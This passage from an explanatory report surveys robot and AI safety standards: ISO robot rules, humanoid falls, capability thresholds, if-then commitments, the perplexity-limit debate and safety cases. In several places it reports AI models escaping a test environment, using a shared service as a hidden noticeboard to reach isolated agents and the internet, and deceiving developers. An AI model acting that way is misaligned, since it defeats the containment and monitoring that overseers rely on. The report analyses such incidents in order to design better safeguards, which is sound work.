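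Under Part 2, the company that installs the robot has to address the hazard from the knife, and Ferraro and colleagues warn that this may be hard. Suppose the complete stop needs grade *c* but depends on a robot stop graded *b* and a tool stop graded *c*. If the installer doesn't know the failure rates, the combination can't be graded higher than *b*. The installer then has to add a separate protective system or find a robot with better safety electronics. Classifying the arm as weak therefore saves its maker work but may create more for the installer.

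### Working beside people

The 2025 edition refers to "collaborative applications" and no longer defines a "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on the job. The robot can follow a person's hand, keep its distance, or limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

The distance a robot must keep from a person depends on how quickly it can stop. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second. If the robot needs half a second to detect her and stop, it must begin doing so while she is at least 0.8 metres away, and farther if it is moving towards her.

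Contact limits depend on the part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose content is now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, allowed a robot to squeeze a hand or the chest with up to 140 newtons, but the face with only 65. For a brief bump, it doubled the limit for the hand and chest but gave no higher limit for the face. A push of 100 newtons could therefore be acceptable at waist height but not at head height.

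A different standard, ISO 13482, also has requirements for physical contact. It covers service robots for personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical robots. By June 2026, ISO had a final draft of a second edition to replace the 2014 edition.

### Robots that fall over when switched off

Stopping an ordinary robot arm usually makes it safe. Its controls can cut power to the motors, and brakes hold up any joint that would drop under its own weight. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts power can create a new hazard by making the robot fall.

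For a rough idea of the danger, treat a robot 1.7 metres tall as a rigid rod that topples from standing. The top hits the floor at

√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second

This is 28 times the Class I speed limit. A real robot would buckle at the knees and fall differently, but it would still be dangerous to anyone under it.

One approach is for the robot to lower itself close to the ground before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Claims Journal, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person came round a corner.

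This makes sense, but kneeling takes power and working joints, so the legs become part of the safety function. Suppose the robot has 12 leg joints, each as reliable as the better drives in the welding arm, and a fault in any of them would stop it from kneeling safely. Their failure rates add up to 14.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is too high for grade *d* even without counting the sensors or the computer. The designers would need more reliable joints, or legs that fold safely when one joint fails.

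ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that work in places closed to the public, need active control to balance and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, explains in its notice about the proposal, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, why the existing standards are inadequate. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial use.

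Work on the draft began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work. By June 2026 the draft had reached the committee stage, several stages from publication. A second part, on using these robots in particular applications, is to follow separately.

### Learned controllers, open-ended tasks and plain language

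*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, distinguishes three kinds of safety, and a robot needs all of them. Functional safety covers parts that fail, physical safety covers a robot touching someone too hard, and behavioural safety covers a robot deciding to do something dangerous when every part works. Behavioural safety is the newest, and its standards are the least developed.

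Failure rates suit parts that wear out at random. A neural network doesn't wear out, but it may make the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises, in every robot that runs the same version. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often owners put their robots in that situation. Measuring that rate by testing alone is slow. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours of realistic testing without a failure. With 100 robots running day and night, that takes almost three and a half years, and engineers might have to restart the test after a software update.

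Robot makers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the network out of the safety functions. The network selects the robot's actions, while a simpler system, built and graded in the usual way, limits its speed, force and working area. This is probably the best option available, and it works however capable the network is. But it covers only dangers that engineers can express as such limits.

Suppose someone tells a household robot to hand a toddler a bowl of soup, and the soup is boiling. The robot moves gently, within every limit on speed and force, and nothing in the instruction would trigger a filter for harmful language. Feng and colleagues argue more generally that an innocent instruction can lead to a dangerous action, and that a text filter can't tell whether a movement is physically safe. They propose also checking each plan against physical constraints, with independent safeguards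 that can block a command while the robot is moving. Those checks would help if the robot tried to lift a pan that was too heavy. They would prevent the scald only if someone had included the soup's temperature and the recipient's age in them.

Open-ended tasks also make it hard to complete the method's first step, setting the machine's limits. The paper cutter had four modes of operation. A household robot that can do 50 tasks with 20 kinds of object in 10 rooms has 10,000 possible combinations, and its owner will think of more tasks.

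In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety, with much less on standards, cybersecurity or social questions.

Some researchers still see risk as rising with capability. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers and arranges systems in layers, from devices that only sense things up to robots with memory and tools. It argues that each added ability gives attackers new ways in, and that a fault in an inner layer can spread to the outer ones. That is a good reason to reassess a robot whenever it gains an ability, but the layers are a poor guide to how badly someone could get hurt. The survey puts self-driving cars a layer below robotic arms, even though a car can do far more damage than most arms.

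### The EU's rule for safety components that learn

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, the makers of most machines can check compliance themselves. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess it first.

Whether a machine-learning system needs an outside assessment depends on what it is used for. A neural network that decides how a robot folds laundry doesn't trigger the assessment if an ordinary circuit stops the robot when someone comes near. But if a much simpler machine uses a self-evolving network to detect people and stop, that safety system must be assessed. This rule applies the strictest checks where a mistake would remove the protection, but it requires no outside scrutiny of the laundry network, which could also make a dangerous decision.

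The regulation also has general requirements for self-evolving control systems, which must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space and must let people correct the machine at any time. These requirements are easier to apply to a welding arm than to a robot sold as able to do anything around the house. It is debatable whether a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory counts as "self-evolving". If it doesn't, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the network, even though a frozen network can still make mistakes that nobody predicted.

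### Do humanoids fall into a gap of their own?

About 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an International Federation of Robotics release on LiveNews.co.nz. The release lists safety standards among the obstacles to wider use, along with cost and the lack of a strong business case.

Robot standards have a gap, but it has more to do with a robot's body and workplace than with its abilities. The engineering association IEEE (2025) reported that most existing robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable when still. Makers of humanoids still have to identify and reduce hazards under general machinery law, but they have no agreed answer to questions such as how a robot should fall or how far away people should be when it does.

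The draft ISO 25785-1 will answer some of these questions for factories, but it has two exclusions that matter for humanoids:

- **Remote control.** The draft leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. According to the robotics federation, many current humanoids still need a remote human operator. The same robot could be outside the standard while a person steers it and inside once it walks by itself.
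- **Public places.** The draft covers only workplaces where the public has no free access. A humanoid that stacks boxes in a shop's stockroom would be covered, but it would come under the rules for service robots when it walked through the door to fill the shelves.

ISO is also working on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, which might eventually help with the second problem. That document was still a working draft in June 2026.

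China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids that take effect in April 2027. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily (北京日报) interview with one of the drafters, the standards recommend that a humanoid near people move no faster than 0.5 metres per second. The limit is the same however skilful the robot is. It doesn't solve the balance problem, because a slow robot can still fall on someone.

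The Chinese standards also set minimum abilities, such as succeeding in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm. An international standard similarly tests legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin, 2026, *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*). Buyers need such figures to compare products, but a success rate that is acceptable for useful work is far too low for a safety function. If people needed a protective stop once an hour and it worked 90% of the time, it would fail 100,000 times as often as performance level *d* allows.

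## When does tying safeguards to thresholds leave a gap?

Risk grows gradually as machines become more capable, but safeguards tied to thresholds arrive in steps, so the remaining risk is usually highest just before each step. This matters only if that risk is more than people should accept, which can happen because a threshold is too high or because nobody can reliably tell which side of it a machine is on. More thresholds would help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

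### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how the gap arises. It is only an illustration, and its risk figures are invented. Capability *c* runs from 0 to 100, and risk without safeguards starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold with each quarter of the scale:

risk = 10^(*c*/25)

One rulebook requires a safeguard at 50 that cuts risk a hundredfold. Another splits the same protection into two steps, a tenfold cut at 25 and a further tenfold cut at 50.

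| Capability | Risk with no safeguards | Risk with one large step | Risk with two smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 49 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

If the rules add safeguards in one large step at 50, risk rises with capability up to that threshold, drops sharply, and then rises again. A machine at 49 is 91 times as dangerous as a slightly more capable one at 50, and nearly as dangerous as the most capable machine on the scale. Two smaller steps would cut the peaks in risk in the lower half of the scale to a tenth of that height. Neither set of rules addresses the rise in risk after 50.

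Under the first rulebook, almost the whole lower half of the scale meets the definition of an intermediate-level gap, because the risk there is higher than the 1 unit the rules allow at 50. Even a machine at 10, with a risk of only 2.5 units, falls in the gap. Whether these machines need more protection depends on how much risk is tolerable. If the limit is 100 units, the risk under the first rulebook never exceeds it. If the limit is 10, machines between 25 and 50 have too little protection, and so do those above 75.

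The model also assumes that risk grows steadily, but the risk from some hazards may rise sharply at some point. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the attempt. If there are ten steps and an AI system gets each one right half the time, it completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 35% of attempts. A threshold set before the sharp rise works well, because there is little risk below it. Setting it slightly too late is a much worse mistake for such a hazard, since improving from 80% to 90% on each step more than triples the success rate.

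### How early does the trigger have to be?

If the limit is 100 units, the danger point in the model is at 50. A company that could measure capability perfectly and continuously could put its trigger there too. A real company needs a margin, because its tests may underestimate a model and because models keep improving before the next test and while engineers build the safeguard. The latest safe trigger is

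trigger = *D* − *e* − *v*(*t* + *b*)

where *D* is the danger point, *e* is the most by which a test might underestimate capability, *v* is the growth in capability per year, *t* is the time between tests and *b* is the time it takes to put the safeguard in place.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, offers realistic sizes for the error and the growth. The data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the model could plausibly be 4.4 points better than its score. The best score has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, according to Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, an analysis of models that anyone can download. For the sake of illustration, treat one point on the index as one point on the invented scale. If the company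 tests every six months and needs three months to build the safeguard,

trigger = 50 − 4.4 − 16.6 × 0.75 ≈ 33

If the company left its trigger at 50, it could have a model at 67 before the safeguard was working. The risk would then be nearly five times the limit. The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Latest safe trigger | Worst risk if the trigger stays at 50 |
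|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months | 33 | 4.7 times the limit |
| Tests every three months | 37 | 3.2 times the limit |
| Tests every six months, with twice the error | 29 | 7 times the limit |
| Tests every six months, with growth twice as fast | 21 | 15 times the limit |

Of these changes, faster growth does the most damage and is the most realistic. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. METR estimated a similar acceleration for Anthropic's models in October 2026. A trigger that left enough margin when a company wrote its policy can therefore become too late even if the policy stays the same.

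The 17-point margin is about a year of progress at the normal rate, so the company would be paying for the safeguard a year before its models reached the danger point, while its competitors might not be.

The same errors limit how much a company can gain by adding tiers. If its thresholds were 12 points apart and it needed a 17-point margin, a model could pass the next threshold before the safeguards for the previous one were ready.

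### Which gaps would more tiers close?

A threshold that is too high is only one of several reasons for a gap, and the reasons need different remedies.

| Why is there a gap? | Example | Would more tiers close it? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is too high | The invented threshold at 50, if the limit is 10 units | Yes | Moving the threshold down |
| Tests can't settle whether a model has crossed | Anthropic's zone of ambiguity in biology | No, but smaller steps would make a doubtful case less costly | Applying the safeguard when in doubt |
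| The threshold measures the wrong thing | A limit on computing power while training methods are improving | No | Measuring something closer to the harm |
| Risk depends more on the setting, or on what a system tends to do, than on capability | Drivers who can't take over in time, and OpenAI's models escaping from a test | Rarely | Rules based on access, setting and behaviour |
| Nobody has specified the safeguards for the top tier | OpenAI's Critical level | No | Specifying them before a model gets there |

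Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels remedy the first problem by covering risks that appear before its critical levels. But thresholds can also be too low. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. A company that does this may restrict a model even when criminals have no access to it or society has already improved its defences.

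Uncertain test results cause more trouble when a lot depends on them. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. Smaller steps would weaken that incentive, because each declaration would require less of the company. But they wouldn't make the evidence clearer, and a company with six doubtful thresholds would have to settle six disputes instead of one.

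Adding tiers helps least when the risk comes from the setting in which a model is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for deciding who may use which AI abilities, points out that company frameworks and government thresholds cover what developers should do as capability rises but give little guidance on who may obtain that capability afterwards. A university laboratory and an anonymous customer could be using the same model, so splitting its tier in two would not distinguish them.

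Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should define risk tiers by capability but may also use a model's propensities, estimates of risk and other measures, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The code also requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't run out of levels. Another tier is of limited use, however, if the company doesn't know what to do when a model reaches it, as was the case for OpenAI with Astra.

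### The case for if-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the best-known defence of thresholds. An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability. In a second paper that year, Karnofsky included a promise to delay deployment if necessary. The aim is to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing AI down unnecessarily. When Karnofsky wrote the first paper, he thought that even the most powerful models weren't yet capable enough to pose such risks.

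The invented model supports part of this case. The hundredfold safeguard removes about 2.5 units of risk at a capability of 10 and 99 units, about 40 times as much, at a capability of 50. If the safeguard costs the same at both levels, a company that applies it everywhere will spend most of its money where it removes the least risk. This is a strong argument for delaying expensive measures, such as security against the best state hackers, until an AI model needs them, but a weaker one for delaying cheap measures such as keeping logs.

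A commitment made in advance is also harder to argue with. A company that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model has a strong incentive to decide that its risks are acceptable. Outsiders can hold the company to conditions it wrote down before it knew how the model would turn out, but only if those conditions are clear. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers a useful test of whether thresholds stated in terms of risk are clear enough, which is that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Anthropic's earlier threshold for new weapons, which the company later reworded, would have failed this test.

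Rivals may find it easier to agree on a conditional promise than on a limit that takes effect today. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what a company should do if it does, and sceptics don't expect to have to act on the promise. Some evidence supports this. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

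However, a single company's if-then commitment binds it only until the company rewrites it, which it is most likely to want to do when the "if" comes true. GovAI notes that Karnofsky himself later led the development of the Anthropic policy that dropped the company's general commitment to pause. The old commitment already had an escape clause that applied if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. GovAI's writers thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

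*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related criticism. It describes triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. It warns well that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But the triggers are hypothetical, and some might have been badly chosen. A model that deceives someone in a contrived experiment is weaker evidence of danger than one that does so while running real systems, and people in 2020 could easily have missed the difference.

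### Could thresholds be stated in risk?

A capability threshold is an indirect way to limit harm. Koessler and colleagues consider a direct limit, called a risk threshold, which sets how likely and how severe a harm may be. For example, a risk threshold could require that an AI model not increase criminals' chance of causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

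Other industries already set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk that a plant will kill a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators between two such limits to keep reducing risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

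Risk thresholds would remove the worst of the sawtooth. A risk limit of 100 units applies equally to machines with capability scores of 49 and 50, and a company that found it was over the limit would have to act whichever tier the machine was in. Risk thresholds also use the same units for different hazards, so two limits in expected deaths are easy to compare, whereas capability thresholds for hacking and biology might allow very different amounts of harm without anyone noticing. Estimates of risk also have to account for the setting, including who can use the model and how well society can defend itself.

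The risk is hard to estimate. A maker of light curtains can work out a failure rate from the reliability of the parts, but nobody has statistics on AI-assisted pandemics. Suppose experts can estimate the risk in the invented model only to within a factor of ten either way. A limit of 100 units could then correspond to a capability anywhere from 25 to 75. At 16.6 points a year, capability would take about three years to cross that range.

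A risk threshold stops a company from deciding after the fact that a high risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company an incentive to produce low risk estimates. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods for detecting misalignment risk suggest that such estimates would be hard to police.

Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose the limit. A model that helps terrorists with toxins may also help scientists with medicines, and people disagree about how much risk is worth accepting for the benefit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to decide this.

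They recommend combining the two kinds of threshold:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the ways in which a capability could lead to harm, and use this to help choose capability thresholds and safeguards that should keep risk below the limit.
3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds seems right for now. Evaluators still test capability, which they can measure better than risk, but the company has to explain why it set a threshold where it did. If it later learns that there are more attackers than it thought, it has a reason to lower the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would not set thresholds from risk estimates alone, and would give the estimates more weight only as they became more reliable.

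### The dispute over perplexity

Computing power is the easiest of these quantities to measure and the least directly related to harm. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues consider such a limit useful only as a first filter for models that need a closer look. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure closer to capability, and Anthropic responded with a public argument about what thresholds should measure.

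The measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

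Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. This is an industry-wide if-then commitment in which the "then" is a limit on progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki didn't suggest where the first limit should be or when it should start. He did publish losses (the logarithm of perplexity) for OpenAI's own models, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest ones.

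A week later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) thought this was a fancy way of saying there were no limits, which is a fair complaint until somebody proposes a number for the limit.

If a company trains a better model with the same computers, a limit on computing power will miss the improvement, but perplexity should show it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

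The first is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which also had about the same loss but were 22 points apart. In the invented model, a 22-point increase would multiply the risk nearly eightfold with almost no change in loss.

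Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed how it divides text into pieces, because it could have innocent reasons for doing so.

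The third drawback is that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the wrong quantity could therefore fail to prevent capability gains and also make each one more dangerous.

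The best evidence on how much progress a perplexity limit would miss comes from Ivanov, who compared 19 reasoning models released over 18 months. At a fixed perplexity, their capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly once a limit gave companies a strong reason to improve their models in other ways.

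OpenAI's history suggests that the proportion of progress a limit would allow varies a great deal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them. But pretraining improved rapidly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a limit today might slow OpenAI much more than one would have in 2023.

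These objections count against relying on perplexity alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. He had already listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the problems. Larsen and colleagues still favour the idea, because even a partial limit would slow progress and companies could add to it later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or if everyone agreed to relax it, models could improve very quickly, leaving little time to test each one. The formula for the trigger requires a much wider margin when growth suddenly rises.

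Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. The second is closer to the danger, but may be hard to test, since a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability. Amodei's outline for legislation would likewise combine speed limits with audits and risk assessments.

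Somebody would have to check any of these measures, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models. Catching a company that had raised its model's perplexity on purpose would be harder, because auditors would have to read its training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether hidden abilities came back.

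## Which requirements can apply at every level?

A requirement can apply at every level only if it makes sense for weak systems. It would be absurd to require a program that sorts holiday photographs to keep out government hackers, but reasonable to ask its maker why it is safe enough, because the answer could be one sentence long. A full answer to that question is called a safety case. AI companies and lawmakers have also tried controls that apply from training to release, and legal duties to test models and report incidents. Most of these measures also cover some systems below the companies' capability thresholds, but few cover the weakest.

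### What goes into a safety case

A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. The claim has to be specific enough to be proven wrong, such as "this robot will not injure the people picking fruit beside it". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers split it into smaller claims, such as that the robot detects people, stops before touching them, and stops safely if its sensors fail. They keep splitting until they can settle each claim with evidence, such as a measured stopping distance.

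The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to neglect. A company can have 400 pages of test results but no safety case if nobody has explained why the test conditions resemble those in which people will use the machine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls these arguments "defensible", which implies that a sceptic must be able to see the reasoning and challenge it.

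Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to show that they had found and controlled the main hazards, instead of relying on inspectors to check each platform against detailed rules. Safety cases suit new kinds of machine, for which nobody has written detailed rules yet. They also work without capability levels, since a more dangerous machine needs a stronger argument that it is safe.

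### Safety cases for machines that act alone

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, centres on a safety case. Koopman, the critic of Level 2 and 3 cars, led the drafting. A company has to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe, get an independent assessor to check the argument, and keep measuring things that could prove it wrong. If the argument relies on the car rarely braking late for cyclists, the company has to keep counting late braking after launch. The standard also lists many hazards and common mistakes for the company to consider, but it sets no pass mark or minimum number of test miles.

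UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it excludes Level 2 cars. Its method, the safety case, could be applied to them too. A carmaker could claim in a safety case that supervising drivers will brake in time, but would then have to account for the test-track experiment in which many didn't.

A method developed at the University of York covers autonomous systems of any kind. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, set out its eight phases. For a robot that picks raspberries, they would go roughly like this:

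1. Describe where the robot will work, including the people around it and the state of the ground.
2. Look for dangerous situations one scenario at a time, such as a child hiding between the rows.
3. Decide how the robot will stay safe in normal work, in a sudden rainstorm and after a failure.
4. Turn those decisions into requirements, such as a maximum stopping distance.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
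6. Work out what happens when something fails, including when the vision system misses a person.
7. Decide what the robot does outside the conditions it was designed for.
8. Test it in simulation and in the field.

The seventh phase addresses a weakness of the middle levels. SAE's definition of Level 3, for example, relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over when the system leaves its intended conditions. McDermid and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay within such conditions, and they want it to remain safe where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical.

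The York method has a separate procedure for parts that learn from data. Engineers have to show, among other things, that the training data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If every picture of a fruit picker showed someone standing, the robot might not recognise one who was crouching.

A robot's hazards depend on its setting as well as its design. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that is physically the same in a factory and a retirement home but poses different hazards in each. Its owner would need a different safety argument for each place, even though the robot's capability level would be the same.

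The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering association, has published safety objectives for autonomous systems that cover the software, the way its parts fit together and the whole machine. McDermid and colleagues find that general guidance of this sort usually lacks objective criteria for judging compliance, which is a drawback of its flexibility. Two competent assessors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing, while an inspector can measure whether a guard rail is high enough.

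### Safety cases in AI training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Google DeepMind already requires a safety case for some releases, but only once a model reaches a critical capability level.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whichever tier the model is in. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. If such a rule had applied that June, when models broke out of their test environment, the developer would have had to explain in writing beforehand why the environment would contain them.

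OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in complex new ways at each new level of capability. The documentation may therefore fall well short of a safety case for some time. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into standard practice.

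### A short safety case for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The agent pays small refunds by itself and asks an employee to approve large ones, which puts it somewhere in the middle of most autonomy scales. The shop claims the agent is safe enough for this job because it can't show one customer's details to another or lose more money than the shop can afford.

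| Smaller claim | Why believe it? | Evidence | What could prove it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds can't cost more than £2,000 a day | The payment system refuses any automatic refund above £50 and stops after 40 in a day | Engineers have read the code and tried to exceed both limits | The agent can also issue gift vouchers, which have no limit |
| Staff catch nearly all bogus requests for large refunds | An employee has to approve each one | The shop hid 100 bogus requests among real ones, and staff rejected 96 | Staff become less careful after months of sensible requests |
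| Customers can't see each other's details | The agent can open only the orders of the customer who is logged in | Testers tried to trick it into opening others | A software update gives the agent wider access |

If the shop gets five bogus requests a month for £300 each, and staff miss 4% of them, it loses an average of £60 a month. If the 4% comes from a test of only 100 requests, the true rate could be about 10%, which would cost £150 a month. The shop could probably bear either loss. It still relies on staff as a safeguard, but it has measured how well they catch bogus requests instead of assuming it.

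The last column is the most useful. The shop might have missed the vouchers if nobody had asked what could prove the first claim wrong. The case also has to expire when something changes. If the shop switched to a new model, it would have to repeat the tests that depend on the model's behaviour. Even the same model would need a new argument if it gained access to the supplier accounts.

### Where safety cases go wrong

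The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the safety case had been prepared carelessly and left many hazards unresolved, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. They were looking for evidence to support what they already believed, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

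Independent assessors help, as does requiring developers to record what would change their minds. For each model that its legal framework covers, OpenAI commits to documenting why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. This gives critics specific claims to check, provided they can see the documentation.

Even an honest author may lack good evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't support very high confidence, such as less than one failure in a billion uses. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose engineers start with no idea of an agent's failure rate and treat every possible rate as equally likely. If the agent completes *n* realistic test tasks without a serious failure, the chance that it will also complete the next *m* without one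 is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 10,000 successful tests, there is a 91% chance that the next 1,000 tasks will all succeed, but only a 50% chance for the next 10,000 and a 9% chance for the next 100,000, which a popular agent could complete in a morning.

Engineers get past this limit by understanding how a system works. If they have read the code for the £50 refund limit and are 99% sure that it contains no relevant mistake, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail in that way, however many refunds the shop pays. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of understanding is currently infeasible for learned systems, because their behaviour comes from training on examples and developers can't follow their inner workings in enough detail.

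They therefore recommend guarding the learned part with simpler systems, as robot makers can. The refund limit is one such guard. A simple guard is much harder to build for a driverless car, which may need machine learning just to detect a pedestrian in front of it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining several different ways of perceiving the road, and dividing the conditions of use into small pieces that are easier to check one by one.

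A guard can also fail because its designers defined the system too narrowly. In OpenAI's July incident, the models wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, and used those files to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. They also reached the internet through the service. A safety case that examined each agent's container separately could have had excellent evidence and still missed the service that all the agents shared.

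A weak model might never have found a way to use the service as a noticeboard, so the same barrier could be adequate for that model and useless for a more capable one. The duty to write a safety case can apply at every level, but each case has to assume an opponent at least as resourceful as the model.

### Controls for each stage of a model's life

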